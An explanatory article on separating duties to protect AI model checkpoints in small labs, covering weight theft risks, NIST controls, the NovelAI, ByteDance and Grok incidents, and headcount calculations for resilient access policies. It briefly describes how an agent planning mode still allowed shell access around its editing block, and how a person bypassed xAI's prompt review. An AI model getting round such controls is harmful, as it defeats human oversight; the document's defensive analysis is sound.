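# Separation of duties in small AI labs: protecting model checkpoints when there are too few people to split the roles

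## What separated duties protect when a few people hold a model's weights

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task among several people so that none of them can complete it alone. The practice comes from accounting, where the best-known example is the company check that needs two signatures. Organizations now apply it to computer systems too, for example by barring programmers from installing changes they wrote. Artificial intelligence (AI) labs have a particular reason to care about it because a trained model is a set of files, which one person with the right access can copy in an afternoon. A large company can assign training, storage, server operation and record keeping to different teams. In a lab with a handful of researchers, the same people do all of this work, so the usual division may be impossible.

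### Checkpoints and where their copies collect

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and whoever copies them has the model. The research organization RAND (2024) studied how AI companies could protect weights from theft and explained why a copy is so valuable. Rebuilding a leading model from scratch takes the chips, data and know-how that went into the original, and training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture (its structure before training, which is harder to keep secret) and the computing power to run it, which RAND priced at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The thief can also run the copy without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

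A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. Training runs for weeks and machines fail, so the training program saves checkpoints at intervals and can resume from the last one. Even a tiny project produces several of these files, and a thief could use any of them. Hugging Face's *microme 125m base*, the download page for a hobby-scale model with 125 million weights, offers three. One holds only the weights, for running the model. Another is a "full checkpoint", which adds the step count and the optimizer's state (figures the training method updates for each weight) so that training can continue. The third is an intermediate save from the stage that turned the model into a chat assistant.

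At two bytes per weight, a common storage format, a model with 400 billion weights takes up about 800 gigabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit connection moves it in under two hours. Nor does a thief need the finished version. Arcee AI, an American startup, published a checkpoint from partway through the training of its model Trinity Large, and its chief technology officer called it one of the best base models in the world, according to VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T-checkpoint offer rare look*. (A base model is one that its developer has not yet tuned for conversation.)

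The training program writes the first copies of the weights to the computing cluster's storage. People make some further copies on purpose, as backups or for local experiments, and guard them less closely than the main one. Other copies are left behind by accident, such as RAND's examples of old training checkpoints and a copy that a researcher meant to keep only for a while. Nobody would notice the theft of these copies, because nobody knows they exist. RAND illustrates the risk with two cases from outside AI. A thief took a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs had records of 17.5 million people, and attackers reached Uber's user data through backups in a less secure environment. RAND therefore treats gathering all copies onto a few monitored systems as a precondition for many other protections. Requiring two people to approve any download from the main storage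 protects very little if a third person has last month's checkpoint on a laptop.

Someone with access to a checkpoint can copy it, alter it, or hide having done either. Copying is the harm that a lab cannot undo. By 2024 RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. Alteration includes deleting a checkpoint, corrupting it, or secretly replacing it with a version trained further to behave differently. A lab can recover from this if it notices in time and still has a clean copy, but each backup it keeps is another copy that could be stolen. Hiding the act means removing or falsifying the record of access. A lab unaware of a theft cannot warn anyone or cancel the stolen passwords, and it will keep building on a checkpoint it does not know was altered.

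Some labs, such as Arcee, publish their weights, and RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once the public can download it. Before release, though, the weights are as worth stealing as any other lab's, and an undetected change to them will reach everyone who downloads the model.

### The four duties of accounting, and control AC-5

Accountants traditionally separate four duties: authorizing a transaction, recording it, holding the asset (custody), and comparing the records with the actual assets (reconciliation). When a company pays a bill, one person approves the invoice, another enters it in the books, a third controls the bank account, and a fourth checks the books against the bank statement. Combining certain duties is dangerous because, for example, a bookkeeper who also controls the bank account can send money to a friend and record it as office supplies. If the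 same bookkeeper also does the reconciliation, they can report that the false entry matches. Two or more people can still get around the separation by combining their access, which is called collusion. But this is harder to arrange than a theft by one person, since the first person has to approach a second, who may refuse and report it.

The matching requirement for computer systems is control AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalog of safeguards, commonly known as SP 800-53, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). AC-5 requires an organization to identify and document the duties that need separating, then define access permissions in its systems to support that separation. NIST lets each organization decide which duties to list and sets no minimum number of people.

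According to the commentary under the control, staff who administer access should not also administer the audit function, meaning the records of who did what. Organizations should also review all their systems together, because a conflict can span several of them. For example, a researcher might have limited rights in the cloud storage but full control of the code repository whose scripts move files out of that storage. NIST describes the aim only as reducing the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion".

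AC-6, the next control in the catalog, requires least privilege, which means each user gets only the access their assigned work needs. In a big company this gives much of the same protection as separation. In a small lab it may remove almost no access, because a person whose work is to train the model, run the servers and repair the storage needs access to all of them.

### Preventive, detective and compensating controls

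A preventive control stops an act before it happens. For example, the storage system might block a checkpoint from being sent outside the lab until a second person approves. This kind of system-enforced rule is called dual authorization. A detective control reveals an act afterwards, for example by automatically messaging everyone in the lab whenever someone downloads a checkpoint.

A compensating control is one that an organization uses in place of a required control it cannot apply, to address the same risk. The term describes why the control is used, so the control itself may be preventive or detective. Suppose only one person in a lab can run its servers, so that person has to manage both access and logs. The lab could send every log entry to an append-only log, where nobody can change or remove old entries, in an account that belongs to an outside accountant. The administrator could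 still misuse the access but could no longer erase the record of it. The administrator could also switch off the forwarding, so the accountant has to know that something may be wrong if entries stop arriving.

Preventive controls usually take priority over those that only detect a problem. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government*, the US Government Accountability Office's rulebook for federal agencies, emphasizes this priority in its 2025 revision, which took effect with fiscal year 2026. The case for prevention is stronger with checkpoints than with money, because a bank can sometimes reverse a payment but nobody can recall a copied file. Even if the lab detects every theft, it may find out only after the model is gone. Detection is nearly as useful as prevention against alteration, provided that the lab still has a clean copy to restore.

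### How small the labs are

Very small teams can train large models. Arcee released Trinity Large, which has 400 billion weights, in January 2026. Arcee's chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, said in an interview for Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models* that thirteen people spent most of their time on the model. The company had trained four models in six months for $20 million, including salaries. By June 2026 it had 30 employees, 14 of them in research, according to AI Engineer's *Local Models*. People outside the company also had some control over the machines. Atkins recalled a couple of days when the data center took the cluster offline to fix bugs.

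Datalab is even smaller. Its chief executive, Paruchuri (2025), reported in *Small AI Teams with Huge Impact* that three people had trained its models, maintained its open-source code and built annual recurring revenue of at least a million dollars.

At Mirendil, a startup that builds tools to automate AI research, one researcher used AI agents to train a coding model from scratch, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026). The researcher chose which ideas to pursue and which results to trust, and the agents ran the experiments. The company is larger than that, and it raised $1 billion in November 2026 at a reported valuation of $5 billion. Still, a model's value is now a poor guide to how many people worked on it during training. Agents don't make up for the missing people, because they ordinarily work with whatever access the researcher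 gives them.

### Four permissions in a lab of five

Suppose a lab has five researchers, one cloud account and one valuable model. Four permissions determine what each researcher can do to the model's checkpoints.

| Permission | What the holder can do | Harm if the holder misuses it | Nearest accounting duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| READ | Read and decrypt checkpoints | Gets at the weights, the first step in copying them | Custody |
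| RELEASE | Approve a copy leaving storage | Lets a copy out of the lab | Authorizing |
| ADMIN | Grant access and change settings | Takes any other permission; allows overwriting or deletion | None |
| LOG | Keep or delete access records | Hides a copy or an alteration | Recording |

The match with accounting is imperfect in two ways. Reconciliation has no row because comparing the log with the list of approved releases requires only a view of both records, not power over the files. The classic four duties also include nothing like ADMIN. A company's bookkeeper cannot rewrite the bank's rules about who may sign, but an administrator can do roughly that by granting access and changing settings, which can undo most other restrictions. ADMIN also governs alteration, because a setting determines whether anyone may overwrite or delete old checkpoints, even though training must constantly write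 new ones.

One researcher in the five-person lab holds all four permissions, though nobody planned it that way. In the first week, this researcher opened the cloud account with a company card and got an administrator login. That login gave the researcher ADMIN, and with it the ability to grant READ to anyone, including the researcher's own account. Because the lab never set up an approval step, anyone with READ also has RELEASE and can send a checkpoint anywhere. The researcher also holds LOG, because the access records are in the same cloud account, where the administrator decides how long to keep them and whether to record file downloads at all.

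Labs then tend to give the permissions to more people instead of dividing them. Arcee's account of its training run, quoted by Interconnects, describes waking up to find an expensive job in a bad state and having to choose whether to restart or rescue it. A lab with that problem gives an administrator account to anyone who might have to fix a job at night. Before long all five researchers hold all four permissions, and each of them could take the model and delete the evidence alone. Much of this access is not needed for the work. RAND observes that most uses of a model do not require free read access to the full weights. A researcher testing answers, for example, can send questions to the running model without touching the files.

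Someone with both READ and RELEASE can take the model, and someone with LOG can cover it up. ADMIN is dangerous by itself, because its holder can acquire the other three. If the lab gives READ, RELEASE and LOG to three different people but lets one of them keep unrestricted ADMIN, that person can still take the model and cover it up alone. The number of people needed to separate the duties depends on which of these combinations the lab forbids.

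All of this applies even if the five have good reason to trust one another completely, because an intruder who logs in as a researcher can do whatever that researcher can do. RAND recounts how an attacker breached LastPass, a company that stores passwords, by getting in through software on an employee's personal computer, recording the employee's keystrokes, and using the captured password to reach sensitive company material. RAND therefore expects measures against dishonest insiders to also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as insiders. A thief with one stolen account would lack the second approval, just as a dishonest colleague would.

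NIST's AC-6 also includes a precaution that is easy for a small lab to adopt. People with security powers use a separate, ordinary account for everything else, so that a password stolen during everyday work does not also give the thief ADMIN access. Sharing passwords weakens separated duties, because a rule that requires two approvals offers little protection when both passwords are in one inbox. RAND cites a finding that 62 percent of employees share passwords by text message or email.

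## Three AI incidents in which one person or one break-in was enough

Few AI companies have explained in public how someone copied or tampered with one of their models, but three incidents left enough of a record to examine. In 2022 an intruder broke into the startup NovelAI, and the weights of its image model ended up on public websites. In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accused an intern of sabotaging model training. In 2025 two unauthorized changes to the instructions of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, reached the public. ByteDance and xAI are far larger than the five-person lab and had enough staff to divide the duties, yet the acts there seem to have required little access.

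### NovelAI: a model copied in a break-in

Anlatan, the company behind NovelAI, was sixteen months old when it had a break-in in October 2022. It had begun with AI storytelling and launched an image generator on October 3 that year. Nieman Lab reported that the launch overloaded the company's infrastructure and that it had to pause the service for emergency maintenance.

The strongest evidence of what the intruder took is in Anlatan's legal complaints. On November 12 it told Google that someone was using a Colab notebook (a page that runs code on Google's computers) to distribute "leaked checkpoint" files, according to a copy of the complaint in a Hugging Face forum post, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*. Later that month Anlatan (2022) asked the code-hosting site GitHub to remove a user's repository that linked to the leaked software. It also contained server code copied from a private Anlatan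 repository that the user had no permission to open. Anlatan listed 23 copies of the repository made by other GitHub users, and wrote that it had caught the same user twice distributing its "model and development code".

The leak included both the checkpoints and code for running the service. The weights would have been usable even without that code, because NovelAI had built its model on Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose architecture was already public. Anlatan did not explain in these complaints how the intruder got in, whose access the intruder used, or what the company changed afterwards. The company learned about the GitHub copies from someone else.

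Anlatan gave no figure for the loss and had no way to reverse it. A takedown removes a page but not the files that people have already downloaded. Some of those people also merged the weights into new models, which hobbyists do by averaging the weights of several existing ones. In the forum thread *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base*, a user asked the maker of one public model whether it contained the stolen weights. The maker replied that a merge might have introduced them, but could not confirm this, having forgotten which models were used.

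About two years later, NovelAI itself published the weights of its oldest anime model for research and personal use. The release was around December 2024, based on the file dates on the download page, NovelAI's *nai-anime-v1-full*. By then the company had newer models to sell. The published model was probably one of the stolen ones, since the generator was so new at the time of the break-in.

### ByteDance: sabotage of a training project

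The ByteDance intern was a doctoral student on the commercialization technology team, which develops the company's advertising technology. According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance alleges that the intern, dissatisfied with how the company allocated resources, tampered with the code of an internal training project in June and July 2024. ByteDance dismissed the intern in August. The case became widely known only in October, when rumors spread on Chinese social media and the company responded with a statement.

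Accounts differ on what the intern damaged. According to Insurance Journal (2024), the lawsuit was about an attack on the infrastructure for training large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In a statement that Futurism quoted in English, ByteDance confirmed malicious interference with the training tasks of one team's research project, but denied any effect on its commercial projects or large models. ByteDance has an interest in making the damage sound limited, but it also has the records, and the rumors came from people whose access to the facts is unknown.

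The reported cost varies even more. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern* (Rogelberg, 2024) put the damage at $10 million in its headline. ByteDance disputed the reported losses and, according to the South China Morning Post, complained that some media accounts were inaccurate. When it sued the intern that November, it asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology (Xu, 2024, *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*). A company suing for damages has little reason to ask for much less than it can show it lost, so the lower figure is the better guide, though it is still one side's claim. *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* (Wang and Jin) reported that a Beijing court had accepted the case, but that does not mean the court found that the intern tampered with the code.

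ByteDance did not explain in its October statement how it discovered the tampering. It said it had dismissed the intern and reported them to their university and to industry associations, and it later sued them, but it announced no change in who could alter training code.

If the allegation is true, the tampering continued into a second month before ByteDance acted. Restoring a clean checkpoint does not recover the computing time or the weeks colleagues spent on sabotaged training runs, and they may also have drawn wrong conclusions from the results. Training runs fail for many innocent reasons, so a researcher whose run goes wrong will usually look for a bug before suspecting a colleague.

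### Grok: one change without approval, and one that bypassed it

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. Changing it takes a line or two of text, is easy to reverse, and doesn't alter the weights. The Grok incidents are therefore weak evidence about checkpoint theft. They are more relevant to checkpoint alteration, because a lab that replaces the checkpoint behind its public service must also decide who may make a change that affects every user.

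In February 2025, users of X noticed that Grok's prompt, which xAI had left open to view, included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed the change and said an employee had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", thinking it would help (Fortune, 2025). He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out.

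Less than three months later, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone modified the prompt of the Grok account that answers questions on X. Grok then began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI gave the same explanation as in February, an unauthorized modification. This time xAI also disclosed that someone had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that the company had investigated and reversed the change.

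xAI did not say how the person got around the review, or whether more than one person was involved. Nor did it say what happened to the staff responsible, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out. Its statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, promised additional checks to keep employees from changing the prompt without review. xAI also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, where, Newsday reported, the public could read them and comment on every change. The cost was mainly embarrassment, and xAI put no number on it.

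In both months the public could see the problem, either in the prompt or in Grok's replies. A lab can't expect the public to notice a problem with its checkpoints, because a stolen copy changes nothing that users see, and a subtly altered model may behave normally in almost every conversation.

Publishing the prompts did help users notice another change in July 2025. The new instructions told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) attributed them to xAI itself. Requiring a second approver limits what one employee can do alone, but it doesn't prevent a change that the company's leaders want.

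### Newer incidents, and the ones that stay private

Several incidents have come to light since then, but none is both well documented and about checkpoints at a small lab. The closest involves Illustrious, a series of image models. By March 2025 its developer, AngelBottomless, was asking people to stop circulating weights that had not been officially released, in *Hello, this is author of Illustrious series*. Similar incidents involving an earlier test version had forced the project to pause for several months. The developer did not say who had leaked the files. If a tester or a paying customer passed them on, dividing duties inside the lab would not have prevented the leak.

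In August 2025, xAI filed a lawsuit accusing one of its first engineers of taking trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports that the engineer sold about $7 million of xAI shares and quit three days later. xAI says the engineer then admitted in writing to having taken trade secrets and tried to cover the tracks. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, says the engineer allegedly uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account. The allegations concern code and training methods, and xAI was no longer tiny, but early engineers tend to keep the broad access they had when their company was small.

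The aftermath also shows that the courts may offer little help once material has left. According to the same commentary, it may be impossible to establish whether stolen code contributed to a rival's model without deep access to that rival's systems. xAI also sued OpenAI, but a judge dismissed the case in June 2026 and did not allow xAI to amend its claims, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* (2026).

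Insiders can also target secrets that checkpoint permissions don't protect. OpenAI's security team found a hidden recording device in the company's offices in September 2026, and the authorities arrested an employee the next month, according to Dellinger (2026), in *Man Accused of Bugging OpenAI Said Elon Musk Was His Role Model*. The charge is unproven.

Outsiders hear about only some of these incidents, and sometimes long afterwards. An intruder breached Suno, an AI music generator company, in November 2025. Suno knew at the time but said nothing publicly, according to Nialler9's *Suno hack alleges the AI music generator scraped Youtube, Deezer, podcasts*. The breach became public when the hacker shared material with a news site. 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* described source code and customer data but did not mention weights. Suno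 said the breach had compromised "no sensitive personal information", according to Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code*.

This skews the evidence toward incidents that were visible from outside. NovelAI's weights appeared on public websites, users saw Grok misbehave, and ByteDance commented publicly after rumors had spread. If a thief copied a checkpoint and kept it private, outsiders would not notice, and the lab might not either. These cases can show how one person's access was enough, but not how often that happens.

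### Would a second approver have stopped them?

Suppose each company had required a second person to approve the act, and its systems had enforced the rule. The likely effect differs by case, partly because the companies left out important details.

| Incident | Powers in one pair of hands | Likely effect of a second approver |
|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | READ and RELEASE; possibly ADMIN | Stops the copying only if every route to the weights requires approval |
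| ByteDance, 2024 (alleged) | Changing code used in a shared training project | May stop the change; otherwise makes it easier to trace |
| Grok, February 2025 | Writing a prompt change and putting it into service | Probably stops it |
| Grok, May 2025 | The same, plus a way around review | None if the same bypass remains |

The February change to Grok is the easiest to judge. The employee was trying to help and, by Babuschkin's account, hadn't asked anyone. With an enforced approval step, a colleague would have had to review the change before it took effect, though the colleague might also have thought it was a good idea and approved it.

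At NovelAI, requiring a second person's approval would have helped most if the intruder was using one employee's stolen login. The download would have had to wait for that approval, and the unexpected request might have alerted the second person. But an image service also has to load the model onto each server it starts, and nobody can approve all of those reads by hand, especially during a launch that is overloading the system. An intruder who controlled one of those servers could therefore have copied the weights without approval. So could one who found a spare checkpoint outside the protected storage, or who had ADMIN and could switch off the approval rule.

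Which safeguard would have helped at ByteDance depends on how the alleged tampering worked. If the intern changed shared code, a colleague reviewing the change might have caught it, though sabotage can look like an ordinary mistake. Even a careless approval would have left a record of who changed what and when, which could have shortened the search once runs started failing. If the intern altered files directly in shared storage, code review would have missed it. Requiring approval for every write to that storage isn't realistic, because training programs save new checkpoints constantly. It would work better to let each researcher's account write only to the folders for its own runs and give it read-only access to everyone else's.

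The May change to Grok is the most troubling for a small lab, because xAI already had the safeguard, a review process, and a person could evidently get around it. Adding another reviewer does not help if someone can skip the review. Dual authorization is harder to get around because the system enforces it. But in the five-person lab, the researcher with ADMIN controls that system's settings and may well want a way to skip approval when a server fails at night. Changes to the approval rule therefore also need a second person's approval, given from an account that the administrator cannot log in to or reset.

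## How many people separation needs

A lab needs enough people to divide the permissions and still cover for anyone who is away. In a lab of five, somebody is often ill, traveling or asleep. If only two people can release a checkpoint, and only together, work stops when one of them is on a plane, and the lab will be tempted to give the other full access.

Li, Tripunitara and Wang, in *Resiliency Policies in Access Control*, worked out how many people separation of duties needs when some may be absent. They began thinking about absences after Hurricane Katrina, because a disaster can keep employees from reaching work just when their organization needs them. The paper is from 2009, but its results do not depend on the technology because they rely only on counting.

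### Two demands that conflict

Suppose an act needs n permissions. If it needs all four of the checkpoint permissions (READ, RELEASE, ADMIN and LOG), then n = 4. Li and colleagues combine two demands:

- **Separation:** no group of fewer than k people holds all n permissions between them.
- **Absence:** after any s people leave, those who remain still hold all n permissions between them.

With k = 2, nobody can carry out the act alone, and with k = 3, a thief would need two accomplices. With s = 1, the lab can still work when any one person is away.

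In symbols, let P be the set of n permissions, U the set of people, and H(u) the permissions in P that person u holds. The two demands are then:

- For every group G ⊆ U with |G| < k, the union of H(u) over all u in G is not P.
- For every group A ⊆ U with |A| = s, the union of H(u) over all u in U but not in A is P.

A lab can easily keep any one person from stealing the model, or keep working when people are absent, if it only has to do one of these. Giving everyone every permission lets the lab keep working with only one person left, but it also lets any of them steal the model. If nobody has any permissions, duties are perfectly separated, but the lab can't do any work.

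For the lab to survive s absences, every permission needs at least s + 1 holders, because otherwise all of its holders could be away at once. With n permissions, the lab must make at least (s + 1)n assignments. But separation requires that no k − 1 people together hold every permission, which limits how many one person can have. If someone holds all but k − 2 of the permissions, then k − 2 colleagues can supply the rest, and those k − 1 people together hold everything. So nobody may hold more than n − (k − 1). With four permissions, the limit is three per person at k = 2, two at k = 3, and one at k = 4.

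*The Authorization Policy Existence Problem* (Bergé, Crampton and colleagues, 2016) describes the same tradeoff for organizations in general. A lax policy leads to security violations, but a strict one may stop the organization from doing its work. A large company can reduce both risks by hiring more people, but a lab of five mostly has to choose which one to accept.

### The minimum headcounts

These limits give two lower bounds on the number of people, and the larger one applies. The lab must hand out at least (s + 1)n permissions and each person may hold at most n − k + 1, so it needs at least ⌈(s + 1)n / (n − k + 1)⌉ people, where the brackets mean rounding up. It also needs at least k + s people, because after s of them leave, the rest must still hold every permission between them, which takes at least k people.

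In three cases Li and colleagues give the exact minimum:

- If s = 0, the minimum is k.
- If k = 2, it is ⌈(s + 1)n / (n − 1)⌉.
- If k = n, it is (s + 1)k, because each person may hold only one permission and each permission needs s + 1 holders.

For the four checkpoint permissions, the minimum headcounts are:

| Separation | Nobody absent (s = 0) | Any one absent (s = 1) | Any two absent (s = 2) |
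|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2: nobody can act alone | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| k = 3: no two people can act together | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| k = 4: no three people can act together | 4 | 8 | 12 |

The numbers in the k = 3 row are higher than the lower bounds, which are 4 people for one absence and 6 for two. Four people are too few for one absence because, for any two of them, there must be a permission that neither holds. Only the other two can hold that permission, and both must hold it in case one is away. Each pair therefore needs a different permission, but four people form six pairs and there are only four permissions.

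Five people are enough. Two of them hold only ADMIN, and the other three each hold a different two of READ, RELEASE and LOG. For a pair to have all four permissions, an ADMIN holder would need a partner with the other three, and nobody has all three. For two absences, Li and colleagues found that the minimum is eight people, using a program that tried every possible assignment. The same pattern works for eight, with three people holding only ADMIN and five sharing the other permissions.

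The five-person lab can thus set k = 2 and still operate with any two people away, or set k = 3 and operate with any one away. It can set k = 4 only if nobody is away. Fairly few people are needed to protect against one dishonest person, but the whole lab is needed if two cooperate.

### An assignment for three people

Three people can meet k = 2 with one absence as follows:

| Person | READ | RELEASE | ADMIN | LOG |
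|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bob | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carl | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Nobody holds all four permissions, and each permission has two holders. If any one person is away, the other two still hold all four.

This assignment satisfies the formula but does not protect the model. It prevents any one person from holding all four permissions, but taking a checkpoint requires only READ and RELEASE, so Alice and Bob can each do it alone. A lab should therefore start from the act it wants to prevent and count only the permissions that act requires.

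For taking the model, n = 2 and k = 2, so the formula gives 2(s + 1) people. Covering one absence therefore requires four people instead of three, because READ and RELEASE each need two holders and nobody may hold both. Three people are again enough if the act is taking the model and also erasing the evidence, which needs READ, RELEASE and LOG. An act that needs fewer permissions can take more people to separate, because there are fewer ways to divide the permissions.

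### Acts that need only one permission

Given enough people, some assignment meets both demands exactly when n ≥ k. If the lab can carry out the act at all, each permission has at least one holder. Picking one holder for each permission gives a group of at most n people who together hold every permission, so no arrangement can require more than n people to take part.

If deleting a checkpoint takes a single permission (n = 1), anyone who holds it can delete the checkpoint alone, however many people the lab employs. Giving the permission to more people to cover absences only adds to the number who can misuse it. Hiring helps only after the lab splits the act into parts, for example by having one person mark a checkpoint for deletion and another confirm it. Dual authorization makes this split in software, and k-of-n key sharing can similarly split the key that decrypts a checkpoint.

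Splitting an act into more permissions can also reduce the number of people needed. At k = 3 with one absence, four permissions require five people, but six permissions require only four. The lab gives each of the six permissions to a different pair of the four people, so any two people lack the permission held by the other two. For k = 3 with three absences, Li and colleagues computed a minimum of ten people with four permissions, nine with five, eight with six, and seven with eight. The minimum can never fall below k + s, which is six here.

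Splitting an act into parts helps only if the act cannot happen without every part. If a lab splits RELEASE into three approvals but the software proceeds after two, the third adds no protection. Each extra part also slows down honest work.

### How ADMIN reduces the count to one

These counts assume that people hold only the permissions the lab gave them, but anyone with unrestricted ADMIN can acquire the other three. In the three-person assignment, Alice and Carl therefore each count as holding all four. Somebody has to hold ADMIN, so if it is unrestricted, the smallest group that holds every permission is one person (k = 1), even in a lab of fifty with only one administrator.

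According to *AuthorityLens* (2026), an analysis of who can make AI agent systems act, a designer who wants an outcome to require more participants has to find every route that any group of the current minimum size could use, then close it or add a participant to it. Closing only one of several routes may achieve nothing. For example, a planning mode in the coding tool OpenCode blocked the agent's built-in editing but still let it run shell commands and delegate work, and neither of the study's two measures changed. Gemini's planning mode removed shell access, and the number of possible outcomes fell from 552 to 76.

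The obvious route to the lab's model is READ plus RELEASE, and the other is ADMIN. Adding a third approver to RELEASE makes the first route harder, but one person can still take the model through ADMIN. The lab also has to split the power to grant access, so that one person proposes a change and another confirms it. Taking the model then requires two people by either route. Four people can cover both routes even when one is absent, because each person can hold one of the two roles on each route. The original owner login of the cloud account is a third route, since it can usually override these rules, so the lab has to split control of it too.

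*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) says that designers should test whether someone could alter, disable or bypass any barrier they believe is final. For an approval rule, the lab can ask whether one person could edit the list of approvers, turn the rule off, or fetch the file from a server that the rule does not cover. The paper accepts that concentrated power may be proportionate when availability matters. A lab may well decide that one person must be able to repair the servers alone at 3 a.m., but it should then count that route as k = 1, however many approvals its other routes require.

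### Temporary stand-ins

A lab of three doesn't have the four people needed to separate READ from RELEASE. Li and colleagues show how delegation, which lets one person temporarily act for another, can reduce the number. In their example, no one person may hold both of two permissions. Keeping both permissions available when one person is absent takes four people if permissions are fixed, two for each permission, but only three with delegation.

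For checkpoints, Alice holds READ, Bob holds RELEASE, and Carl holds neither. If only Alice is away, Carl receives READ until she returns. If only Bob is away, Carl receives RELEASE until he returns. The lab can keep working with any one of the three away, and nobody ever holds both permissions at once.

The weakness is that a copy lasts longer than the permission used to make it. Carl could copy a checkpoint to another folder on the lab's systems while standing in for Alice, then approve sending it out a month later while standing in for Bob. His permissions would look normal on both days. Giving Alice and Bob different stand-ins would prevent this, but then the lab needs four people again. The lab could instead have the system record who has handled each checkpoint and block Carl from approving any file he has read. That works only if the system can identify renamed or re-encrypted copies,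 or if it prevents people from making copies outside the protected storage.

The lab also has to decide who declares a colleague absent. If Carl can do it alone, he can mark Alice absent to get READ, mark her present again, and then mark Bob absent to get RELEASE. A simple safeguard is to require the colleague who is still there to confirm the absence. Anyone who can edit the delegation rules without a second person's approval has the same power as an unrestricted administrator.

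### Separating each task instead

Delegation still controls which permissions people hold. A lab can instead control which steps they perform in a particular task. Bergé and colleagues call the first kind of rule static and the second dynamic. A static rule might forbid anyone to be both a requester and an approver. A dynamic rule lets the same person do either job but not both for the same request, so Alice and Bob can approve each other's requests but not their own.

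The workflow satisfiability problem is to determine whether the available people can complete such a task. Wang and Li (2007), in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems*, define it by the task's steps, the people who may perform each step, and rules relating the people who perform different steps. The task is satisfiable if someone can be assigned to every step without breaking a rule. Crampton, Gutin and Yeo (2012), in *On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem*, give the example of a company that orders goods. One employee signs a note that the goods have arrived, and a different employee must countersign it before anyone approves the payment.

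If anyone may perform any step and the only rules are that certain pairs of steps need different people, finding the smallest number of people needed is a graph coloring problem. Each step is a dot, and a line joins any two steps that need different people. Each color stands for a person, and dots joined by a line must have different colors. The smallest number of colors that works is the smallest number of people needed.

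Consider a release of a checkpoint with four steps: request, approve, execute (make the copy) and review the log. The lab starts with three rules:

- The approver is not the requester.
- The person who executes the copy is not the approver.
- The person who reviews the log is not the one who executed the copy.

Two people are enough if the only rule is that nobody performs two consecutive steps. Alice makes the request, Bob approves it, Alice executes it, and Bob reviews the log.

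The flaw is that Bob reviews a release he approved. If the approval was careless or dishonest, he has a reason not to point it out. So the lab adds a rule that the reviewer cannot be the approver. Approve, execute and review now all need different people, so they form a triangle in the drawing, which takes three colors. Alice can still request and execute, but Bob approves and Carl reviews the log.

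Not every added rule requires another person. If the lab had instead required the reviewer to be someone other than the requester, the two-person version would have complied, because Alice requests and Bob reviews. In general, two people are enough unless some of the rules form a loop with an odd number of steps.

Checking the rules one at a time can miss a shortage of people. If four steps all need different people, three people can satisfy the rule for any two steps but not all the rules together. Wang and Li reported that an earlier published algorithm for deciding whether a group can satisfy all the rules was incorrect, and proved that the problem is hard in general. It is easy for a small lab, because five people can fill four steps in only 625 ways and a short program can try them all.

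Covering absences also takes fewer people under this approach. If everyone may perform every step, any three people can complete the three-person version, so covering one absence takes four people and covering two takes five. The advantage shrinks when people are qualified for different steps. Suppose Alice can request or approve, Bob can only request, and Carl can only approve. If Alice makes the request and Carl then falls ill, nobody is left to approve it, whereas Alice could have approved a request from Bob. This is why Wang and Li treat absences during a task separately from absences before it starts, and why a small lab should use its most flexible person last.

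The lower headcount is enough only if everyone goes through the workflow. If all five researchers can read the storage directly, any of them can skip the four steps and copy the file, much as someone got around xAI's review process in May 2025. *Results in Workflow Resiliency* (Fong, 2018) describes how workflow systems avoid this problem by attaching permissions to steps instead of people, so that a person gets a permission only when assigned to the step that needs it. The software must then hold the permissions and keep a reliable record of who did what. If anyone can change that software alone, k drops back to 1.

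### Friendship, pressure and trust

In the mathematics, people are interchangeable and independent, but Wang and Li note that two people are much more likely to collude if they are close relatives. They therefore argue that a rule should exclude people with a conflict of interest, not just require two different people. In their university example, the people who review a grant proposal must have no conflict of interest with the person who prepared it.

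Co-founders of a lab may be friends, former classmates or a couple. Suppose that three of the five researchers founded the lab and approve one another's requests without reading them. Of the ten pairs of researchers, three provide no real check. The founders therefore count as one person with all their combined permissions. The lab can still meet k = 2 with one absence if those combined permissions are not enough for the act. It can no longer meet k = 3 with one absence, even though it has the five people the table calls for.

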